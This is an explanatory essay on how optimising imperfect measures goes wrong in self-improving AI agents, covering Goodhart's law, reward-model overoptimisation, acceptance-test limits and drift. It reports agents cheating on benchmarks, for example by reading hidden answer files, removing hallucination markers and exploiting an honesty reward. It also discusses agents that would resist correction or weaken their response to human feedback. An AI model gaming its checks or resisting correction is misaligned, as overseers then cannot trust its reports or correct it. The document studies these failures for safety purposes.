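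The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a self-improvement loop can run with little desire to improve on the agent's part. A separate model reads the agent's test results and describes one possible improvement as an ordinary software request. The agent carries out the request like any other coding task, and could do so even if nothing identified the code as its own. A fixed script starts each round, and the improvement would stop without it. Hyperagents is a less clear case, because its agent keeps notes, makes plans and sets itself targets over many rounds. But each round still begins with an instruction to modify the code.

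We could test whether an agent wants to improve or only carries out improvements by giving it an unrelated task and an unguarded chance to edit its own code. If it wants to improve, it should be inclined to edit the code, and to look for another way if we block the first. Otherwise, it should finish the task and stop.

The distinction affects which of the earlier arguments apply. Unlike an agent that only carries out requests, an agent that wants to raise its benchmark score has a reason to stop engineers from changing the benchmark, just as the chess robot has a reason to keep its goal. But a system might change from one kind into the other. In the experiments on OpenAI's o3, further training made the model more inclined to do what it believed its grader wanted. The agents in STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents use models with frozen weights, so their loops can change only the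 code and instructions around the model. A loop that also retrained the model on its successes could make it want to succeed.

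## How optimising an imperfect measure goes wrong

Most of these loops rely on a score, which is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. A proxy that can tell poor versions from decent ones can still be a poor guide when a loop searches thousands of versions for the highest score. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. The damage depends on why the proxy and the target differ and on how hard the loop searches.

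### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising an imperfect measure can go wrong. All four can affect a team choosing between versions of a coding agent.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the team tests 1,000 versions on 100 tasks each and keeps the top scorer, that version is probably both good and lucky, so it will tend to score lower on the next 100 tasks. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

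*Extremal* Goodhart happens when the search goes beyond the range in which the team learned how the proxy relates to the goal. Suppose that, among ordinary versions, those that write longer explanations also write better code, so the team starts scoring versions by explanation length. This works for choosing between a version that writes half a page and one that writes two pages. But a version that writes 300 pages about every patch gets the best score, even though nobody can use it.

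In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. Careful agents write many tests and good code. If the team instructs an agent to write 50 tests per patch, it writes more tests but is no more careful. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which teaches the students nothing.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. If the team pays a contractor for every point of improvement, the contractor may train the agent on the test tasks. (In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.) The agent can also be the adversary if it aims for a high score and can work out what the script checks.

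Testing each version on more tasks would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't help with the 300-page explanations, the pointless tests or the contractor.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

The regressional form is the easiest to calculate. Let *V* be a version's true value and *E* the error in measuring it, so that the team sees only the proxy

U = V + E

Suppose *V* and *E* are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true value to expect from a version with a known score. With averages of zero, it is

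Expected V = U × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E) = U / 2

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The standard deviation of *U* is √2 times that of *V*, so the highest *U* among 1,000 versions is about 4.58 on average, and half of that is luck.

| Versions tested | Score of the winner | Its expected true value | Best true value if the team could see V |
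|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The winner is worse than its score every time, and the team always gets about 29 per cent less than it would with a perfect measure. But searching longer still helps, so an imperfect measure doesn't by itself make further optimisation harmful.

Better measurement may help more than a longer search. If the team tests each of the 1,000 versions four times, with independent errors, and averages the results, the winner's expected true value rises from 2.29 to 2.90. Testing 4,000 different versions once each would take the same number of tests but raise it only to about 2.6.

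### Errors with heavy tails

This reassuring result depends on large errors being very rare. Under a normal distribution, errors above 4 are about 100 times as common as errors above 5, so a very high score most likely comes partly from a high true value. Extreme values are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, because their frequency falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose instead that bugs in the scoring script inflate some versions' scores, and that the chance of an error greater than *x* is 1/x² for any *x* above 1. The top-scoring version out of 1,000 will then typically score more than 30, but its expected true value is only about 0.08. With a million versions, that expected true value falls to about 0.003. The top scorer is nearly always an ordinary version with a very large error. For example, a score of 30 could come from a true value of 2 and an error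 of 28, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 30. The second explanation is much more likely, because an error of 30 is almost as common as an error of 28, while true values near 2 are only about one-seventh as common as true values near 0.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a measure's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields nothing better than an average, unselected version. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the same selection yields unlimited true value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and prove that the tail of the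 error determines which one applies.

Evaluators already use this pattern. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 by first checking the runs with suspiciously high scores. They then read every run on the three families of tasks where they had found cheating, and found many more attempts, most of which had been missed because they failed and left the score low.

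Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. This penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model produces a reply with a mistaken reward of 1,000 once in a million attempts, and training raises this to once in a hundred without otherwise changing the model's behaviour. The average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08. By comparison, picking the best of 1,000 ordinary replies gives a KL divergence of about 5.9.

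Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found that their rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards but found only small gains, from texts that a normal model would almost never write. But light tails guarantee good results only if the error is independent of the true value. Suppose a test measures exceptional versions exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. A score of 6 is far more likely to come from an ordinary version with a large positive error than from a version whose true value is 6. However high the team sets the passing score, it will mostly select versions with a true value of no more than 1.

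### Objectives that leave something out

A measure can also be incomplete, even if it has no noise. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers want advertising revenue, high-quality engagement, varied content and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and variety are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers choose revenue plus engagement as the proxy. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimisation might proceed like this:

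| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises and then falls below where it started. At first the system gains a lot of revenue by giving up a little variety, which is worthwhile. Later the revenue gains become small and the losses of variety large, but the proxy still rises.

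Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever attributes the designers leave out and whatever optimisation method the robot uses, if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition matters in practice because leaving tidiness out of a coding agent's objective can do only limited damage, while leaving out security could expose every customer's data.

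### When a proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. A proxy is unhackable if this can never happen, although it may stay the same when the true reward improves.

Suppose three versions of an agent have true values of 1, 2 and 3, and a pass-or-fail test scores them 0, 0 and 1. If the team can choose only among these three, the test is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse version above a better one. But the test becomes hackable if the team can also deploy a mixture that uses the worst version 60 per cent of the time and the best 40 per cent of the time. The mixture has an average true value of 1.8 and an average score of 0.4, so the test ranks it above the middle version,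 which has a true value of 2 but scores 0.

True value of the mixture = (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 3) = 1.8

Proxy value of the mixture = (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.4

The proxy ranks the mixture above the middle version, which scores 0, but the middle version is really worth more. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, the only unhackable proxies either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally. For a finite set of policies, however, useful simplifications exist under a mild condition, according to another of their theorems as corrected in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

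*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is demanding. A proxy counts as hackable even if it misranks two terrible versions that no competent search would select. The theorem therefore shows that almost every proxy could mislead somebody, but not that optimising one will make things worse.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured when the decline begins. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgement with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers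 and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

The gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

Best of n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β how quickly they run out. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the results would be:

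| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

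Normally distributed noise alone, as in the simple example, can't explain these curves. With such noise, the expected true value always rises with the proxy score, but here the gold score fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depended on the true value, so that answers that exploited the proxy's mistakes also tended to be bad. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

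The experiment used models that are now very old, and its "true" score was itself the output of another neural network. Developers now rely more on rewards that a program can check, and they train agents that use tools. These agents can often access the files and programs that determine their score, so they have more ways to raise it than writing a flattering answer.

### How often current models cheat

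The security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat for a higher score (reward hacking) in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

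Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, found much higher rates a few months earlier. They gave agents hard assignments in ten categories and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from visual clues, but the image's data point to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the file doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read it does. Three models appear in both sets of results:

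| Model | Frontier Hazard Tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

On both benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the other two models, but a model's cheating rate also depends on its harness and instructions. When Phan and colleagues moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from its own harness to a general-purpose one, its average rate rose from 42 to 97 per cent. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating substantially, but reminding Gemini 3.8 Flash to submit its own work made it cheat more. After seven of its protein designs were rejected, one Claude Opus 5 agent wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next step.

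CheatBench counts failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones, so its figures measure how willing agents are to cheat rather than how much cheating inflates their scores. A low rate is limited evidence of honesty, because the benchmark covers only the opportunities to cheat that the researchers thought to plant.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and acted on a smaller share of those they discovered. But *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports no clear trend with capability in the institute's cybersecurity tests, and suggests that training methods matter more. Every model the institute tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had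 done as wrong less than half the time.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter for an agent that works all day. If an agent has 100 independent chances to cheat and a 0.8 per cent probability of taking each one, it has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is over 98 per cent. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan therefore wants rates very close to zero.

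### Whether general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from problems like these that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. A trained model never satisfies its training objective perfectly, because its size, data and computing power are limited.
2. The training objective never captures everything the developers want.
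3. Under strong optimisation, such gaps can make further progress on the objective useless or harmful.
4. Nobody can tell in advance where the harm will begin.
5. Developers should therefore stop before they reach that point, either by ending training early or by restricting the model's capacity.

They add that a capable agent with the wrong objective would have reason to resist correction, so passing the point could be irreversible.

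The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third describes an outcome that is possible, as Gao and colleagues' curves show, but not inevitable. For example, more optimisation always helps when the errors are independent and normally distributed. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results on tails hold only for particular families of distributions, but they consider the harmful case a plausible default because a general-purpose system can go wrong in many ways its objective doesn't mention.

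The fourth step creates a difficulty for the fifth, because if nobody can locate the point where harm begins, nobody can know that a given limit lies below it. Choosing a unit for the limit is also difficult. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar effect, so the same KL limit would be stricter for reinforcement learning than for best-of-*n*.

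Developers who can't find the point in advance can still notice when they have passed it. They can have experts periodically examine a sample of the model's work, and stop when the experts' ratings fall while the proxy keeps rising. This works only if the harm is visible in the sample and the developers can still undo it. The argument for a limit is therefore strongest for agents that might conceal what they do or cause irreversible damage. The argument for limiting all general-purpose AI is much weaker, because the danger also depends on how good the measure is.

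### Measures that are nearly exact

Some measures are very rarely wrong. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Unless the checker has a bug, a proof it accepts after an AI has tried a million is as trustworthy as one it accepts on the first attempt. Moser and colleagues used Lean to check three of their own theorems about self-improvement.

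In one of those theorems, Moser and colleagues prove that no acceptance test that always reaches a verdict can approve every real improvement and nothing else. They construct a version of the system that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test approves it and well if the test rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A system can avoid wrong approvals by rejecting any change it can't prove is an improvement, but like the Gödel machine it will then miss some real improvements.

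An exact check also covers only the statement somebody wrote down. Suppose a team asks an agent for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order. The team should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. More optimisation makes the agent more likely to find such a gap, but the team can read the statement and close the gap. This is much harder when a neural network scores the answers.

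Whether a measure is exact also depends on the question it is used to answer. In CheatBench's mathematical tasks, the agents had to prove a conjecture independently, and their rates of cheating ranged from 52 to 98 per cent. If an agent copied a correct proof, Lean would rightly accept it, but the team would learn nothing about whether the agent could prove the theorem itself. A loop that used such tasks as its acceptance test could select agents that are good at finding other people's proofs.

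### What the remedies cost

Where no exact measure exists, developers can optimise less. In the illustrative best-of-*n* curve above, stopping at 148 answers instead of 60,000 raises the gold score from 0.66 to 1.00. Stopping at 10 gives 0.83, so in this case stopping much too early lowers the score less than stopping much too late. But developers need the gold score to find the peak, and if they could easily obtain it, they would optimise it instead of the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score for a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

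Using several measures helps if their errors are independent. With two equally noisy tests instead of one, the best of 1,000 versions by average score has an expected true value of 2.65 instead of 2.29. If the two tests have the same errors, the second adds nothing. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that extra hidden tests barely improved detection of cheating on programming problems, whereas a language model judge worked very well in clear cases. But an agent can also learn to exploit a judge. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

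Capping the score stops a single enormous error from dominating the selection, but it also hides real differences above the cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward stopped at a fixed level. A cap also removes the warning that a suspiciously high score can give. METR couldn't search for such scores on tasks where the maximum score was 1.

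Quantilisation means choosing at random from the best fraction of options instead of always taking the top one. It addresses the concern in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that "optimizing too hard" leads away from typical options, where the proxy is more reliable. Suppose one version in 1,000 is disastrous but scores higher than any safe version. A team that tests 1,000 versions and takes the top scorer has a 63 per cent chance of choosing a disaster. If it picks at random from the top ten, the chance is about 10 per cent. In general, choosing at random from the best 1 per cent makes any kind of disaster at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the team chose at random from all the options.

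Picking from the top-scoring 1 per cent of versions gives a worse result when the measure is sound. In the example with normal errors, the expected true value falls from 2.3 to about 1.9. With the heavy-tailed errors, it rises from 0.08 to about 0.2, which is still poor. The method also depends on most of the options being harmless. If half of an agent's attempts involve cheating and cheating raises the score, the top 1 per cent may all involve cheating.

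Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds. At each stage, people pick the attributes that matter most in the current state of the world, let the robot improve them for a short time, and then choose again. In the recommendation example, the designers would switch to variety and well-being once these had become scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this yields steady gains if the robot moves slowly enough and reduces attributes left out of the proxy only when doing so helps the proxy. If the robot also leaves the omitted attributes unchanged at each stage, and people choose the right pairs to trade off, the process reaches the best possible state.

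These guarantees come from replacing the objective regularly, so a fixed objective is a disadvantage here. People have to keep paying attention and correctly judge what matters most, even when they can't measure it well. The robot also has to let them change its objective, and an agent that protects its present goal would have a reason to stop them.

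## How errors in the measure build up over repeated rounds

Each version that an improvement loop accepts becomes the starting point for the next, so small errors can accumulate. If an acceptance test approves a harmful edit in 2 per cent of rounds, the chance that it approves at least one in 50 rounds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A test that never approved harmful edits would prevent this, but the loop would make little progress unless the test also approved good ones.

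### What an automatic test can guarantee

Moser and colleagues call an acceptance test *sound* if every change it approves raises the intended score *J*, and *complete* if it approves every change that raises *J*. Each property is easy to get alone, since a test that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. No automatic test that always finishes can have both, even for some very simple scores. For example, let J(p) be 1 if program *p*, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

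Suppose that *V* is a sound and complete test that always finishes.

1. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Let *q* be a program that runs *V* on the proposed change from *p* to *q*, then outputs 0 if *V* approves the change and 1 if *V* rejects it.
3. If *V* approves the change, J(q) = 0. The change is no improvement, so *V* is not sound.
4. If *V* rejects the change, J(q) = 1. The change is a real improvement, so *V* is not complete.

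The second step needs a program that can refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that one exists. The argument works for any score that depends only on what programs do, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another.

Adding randomness to the test doesn't help. If a test that flips coins gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time, running it on every possible sequence of flips and taking the majority verdict would give a deterministic test that is always right, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the test makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists, and an agent that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them. For much the same reason, no search procedure can always find even one improvement when a list of proposals contains one.

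These are worst cases. Few coding agents contain a copy of their own acceptance test, and Moser and colleagues don't claim that useful tests are impossible. The theorem matters most for agents that can anticipate their results on the test.

### Time limits and proofs

The impossibility disappears if the loop limits the number of proposals and the time for generating and running each one. Suppose it considers 20 proposals in each round and gives each program one minute to run. It can then run the current version and all 20 proposals in 21 minutes and pick one with a higher score, if there is one. The trick with *q* no longer works, because a program that ran the whole search inside itself would run out of time and score 0.

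This search picks only programs that raise the score, and it always finds one if the list contains one. But the score now measures whether a program outputs 1 within a minute, not whether it ever does.

Designers can instead keep the original *J* and give up completeness by approving only changes that come with a proof, as the Gödel machine does. This test is sound if its proof system proves only true statements, but it will miss infinitely many real improvements.

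A computer can list every proof in a fixed system. Suppose every real improvement had a proof. Then for any program that never outputs 1, the list would eventually include a proof that replacing it with a program known to output 1 is an improvement. We could find out whether any given program outputs 1 by running it while searching the list, because eventually either the program would output 1 or the proof would appear. But this is a version of the halting problem, which no procedure can solve for every program. So some improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of them, because the designers could add a finite number of missing cases to the test by hand.

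### A rising score and a falling one

Time limits restore the guarantees for a single round, but Moser and colleagues show that they don't protect the intended score over many rounds. Suppose designers want an agent to solve six tasks and don't mind how long it takes, but the acceptance test stops each task after one minute. The first version solves all six tasks, but too slowly to pass the test on any of them. Each update speeds up one slow solution and breaks another, so the test score rises while the agent solves fewer tasks.

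| Version | Solved within a minute | Solved slowly | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The test accepts all three updates, and each acceptance is correct by the test's standard. The loss can occur without anyone trying to fool the test. None of these programs refers to the test or predicts its result, and the loss occurs only because a slow success and a failure both score 0. The edit described at the start, which made the coding agent skip slow tests, could begin a chain of this kind.

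A time limit long enough for the slow solutions would reveal the loss. The four versions would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the loop would reject the first update. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest a short limit in most rounds and a longer one occasionally.

The damage in this example is also limited. Every task that counts towards the timed score is a real success, so the true score can never fall below the timed one. There is no such limit with a reward model that gives high marks to wrong answers, and its score can keep rising while the true score falls to zero.

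### Reusing the same test tasks

A loop can also go wrong when its measure is right on average but is applied repeatedly to the same sample of tasks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three causes of error. First, the best of several candidates in a round has probably been lucky, as in the earlier example of choosing among noisy scores. Second, running many tests gives chance more opportunities to produce a false success. The third cause arises only when tasks are reused. The system bases new changes on earlier results from the same tasks, so its proposals gradually become suited to those tasks. Standard statistical corrections deal with the first two causes but not the third, because they assume that the candidates were designed without using the test data.

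Their solution, called REUSE, tells the system only which candidate it accepted, if any, and keeps the scores secret. The system can then learn about the test tasks only through the sequence of decisions. There are a limited number of possible sequences, and each one determines which candidates the system would propose next. REUSE divides its allowance for errors among all of them. With *K* candidates per round, the share for each comparison in round *t*, after *p* acceptances, is

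δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

Here α is the chance of ever accepting a false improvement, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which *p* of the earlier rounds had acceptances. If α is 5 per cent and there are eight candidates per round, the share is 1 in 640 in the first round and about 1 in 490 million in the tenth, after two acceptances. If the coin-flip test described earlier used the whole share, a candidate that lost no tasks would have to gain 10 tasks to pass in the first round and 29 in the tenth.

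Sun and colleagues tried this on a program that predicts the type of forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and every acceptance rule used the same 2,000 test examples throughout. They then measured the real effect of each accepted change on 50,000 other examples. The table covers 30 runs.

| Rule | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that didn't help, all runs | Real gain in accuracy |
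|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the top scorer if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Test each candidate at a 5% threshold | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Divide the 5% equally among 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE probably beat the equal division because its threshold is much looser at the start, when large improvements are easiest to find. The simplest rule accepted 75 changes that didn't help, nearly a fifth of all it accepted, yet its final program was as accurate as REUSE's. Most of those mistakes must have been small enough for later gains to outweigh them. So this experiment shows that reuse produces false improvements, but not that they add up to a decline. It covers only one prediction task, where changes affect only accuracy. A useless change to an agent that handles customers' data might do harm that accuracy doesn't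 capture.

### Losing the ability to learn

Some changes improve an agent's results today but make it harder for the agent to learn from evidence later. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility–learning tension. Their analysis depends on a learner's capacity, which is roughly the variety of patterns it can represent. The usual measure of capacity is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way.

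Suppose a learner sorts points on a line into positive and negative by fitting a polynomial curve. A curve of degree 1 is a straight line and can change sign only once. A curve of degree 9 can change sign up to nine times, so it can match any labels on 10 points. If those labels came from coin flips, the degree-9 learner would get all 10 right and still do no better than chance on new points. Raising the degree never worsens the fit to the training points, so an agent that judges changes by this fit has little reason to stop raising it.

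Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a standard guarantee if and only if the whole collection of models it could reach has limited capacity. The guarantee is that some fixed number of examples, wherever they come from, will probably bring the learner close to the best model in the collection. Limiting capacity at each step is not enough. For example, an agent that fits polynomials and can always add one more degree has no overall limit, even though each polynomial has a finite degree.

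The theorem shows what an agent loses if its capacity grows without limit, but not that agents will grow this way. To prove that an agent would keep accepting such changes, Wang and colleagues assume that its utility includes an explicit bonus for capacity, which few designers would choose. An agent can also lose the guarantee and still be able to learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than the theory supports. The result is therefore a reason to check for this failure, not evidence that it is common.

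They propose accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. It must keep the learner within a collection of models fixed in advance, and it must reduce the measured error by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest gap between measured and true error for any model in the collection and τ is the real improvement required. If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 2, the measured error must fall by at least 8 points, which ensures that the true error falls by at least 2. A learner that starts with a true error of 30 per cent can then accept at most 10 changes if the best model in the collection has a true error of 10 per cent.

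This rule lets the loop reuse the same test examples because ε covers every model in the collection at once. REUSE limits what the system learns from the test, whereas the two-condition rule limits what the system can become. Both protections fail if the agent can rewrite the rule itself. Wang and colleagues say that something must protect the rule from the agent, and that they haven't fully solved how to protect that safeguard.

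*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a later position paper, applies the idea to human correction. Suppose an agent learns from both task rewards and people's corrections, and each self-edit halves the weight it gives to corrections. After five edits, the same correction has about 3 per cent of its original effect. The agent may still do its tasks perfectly, so an acceptance test based on those tasks would not detect the change. The paper proposes testing how far a fixed set of corrections moves the agent after it edits itself. The evidence so far is a small synthetic study, which illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that deployed systems lose their responsiveness this way.

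### Drift in experimental loops

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues tried to measure drift as it happened in *SAHOO* (2026). They had the open model Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each. Their "goal drift index" compared each answer with the model's first one, combining changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the distribution of answers. They had set a danger threshold of 0.44 based on a small trial. They also checked each answer against explicit constraints, such as not making up facts.

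| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The truthfulness tasks improved least and produced all the broken constraints. More than half of these were fabrications and another 28 per cent were cases of overconfidence. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that revising for fluency works against accuracy. That is plausible, since a program can check whether code runs more easily than whether a fluent sentence is true.

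The drift index is harder to interpret. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one changes the answer's meaning, so the index can rise when the model improves. It would also stay low if the first answer was harmful and later ones resembled it. The researchers credit their safeguards with keeping drift low, but they only conjecture that a loop without safeguards would have done worse. The paper also gives two figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5 and 91.5 per cent. The model revised individual answers without any lasting change to its weights or tools, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about self-improvement.

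*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies lasting changes to code in tasks that involve permissions. In an example that shows the main problem, an agent checks whether it has permission before every protected action. To save time, an edit makes it remember the answer and check again only when the version number of its access token changes. The edited code passes every test. Later, the service starts to let people delegate permissions. Someone further up the chain of delegation can now withdraw permission without changing the token's version number, so the agent keeps using its access after it has been withdrawn.

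The researchers introduced rule changes like this into 48 runs that used the selection methods of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar open system. Language models had been editing the programs for eight rounds, with full testing in each round. The tests changed along with the rules, but the archive still held the old scores.

| After 60 edits | Unsafe on the updated tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
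|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by old scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Selection by new scores | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In a continuation to round 100, selection by old scores kept the same 22 unsafe programs, although every affected archive already contained a correct one. In a related experiment, retesting only the programs chosen for further editing did not change how many unsafe programs were running at the end. To reduce that number, the loop also had to retest the program it ran.

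A second kind of failure can occur without any change in the rules. When the current program and all the proposed replacements fail their tests, many loops keep the current program. Starting from 42 programs that had already failed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced eight rounds in which every option failed, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced six. In all of these rounds, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while going back to the original program restored safety.

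Whether an error persists also depends on which version of the code the model edits. Three weaker models tried to repair the same 42 failed programs. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed code, but only one was when they edited the original. A loop that always builds on its latest version can therefore make a mistake hard to remove. These experiments used small tasks with correct tests and a safe starting program, so they show how such failures persist but not how often they would occur elsewhere.

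### Frozen and revisable measures

The old scores failed because they stayed the same while the rules changed, but a fixed measure can also become useless when nothing outside it changes. Once an agent solves 99 of 100 test tasks, a slightly better version and a much better one will get nearly the same score. A fixed check also gives an agent a fixed target. tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) describes a system whose benchmark score rose from 20 to 50 per cent, the same figures as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The system also learned to remove the markers meant to reveal its hallucinations. A check that counts those markers would then find no hallucinations, however many there were.

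One response is to improve the measure along with the agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that a loop can get no better than whatever it uses in place of human judgement, and finds that researchers now use improvement loops on the evaluators too. But a measure that changes can drift. If an agent's work stays the same but an increasingly lenient grader gives it 2 more points each round, the loop will record a gain of 10 points after five rounds.

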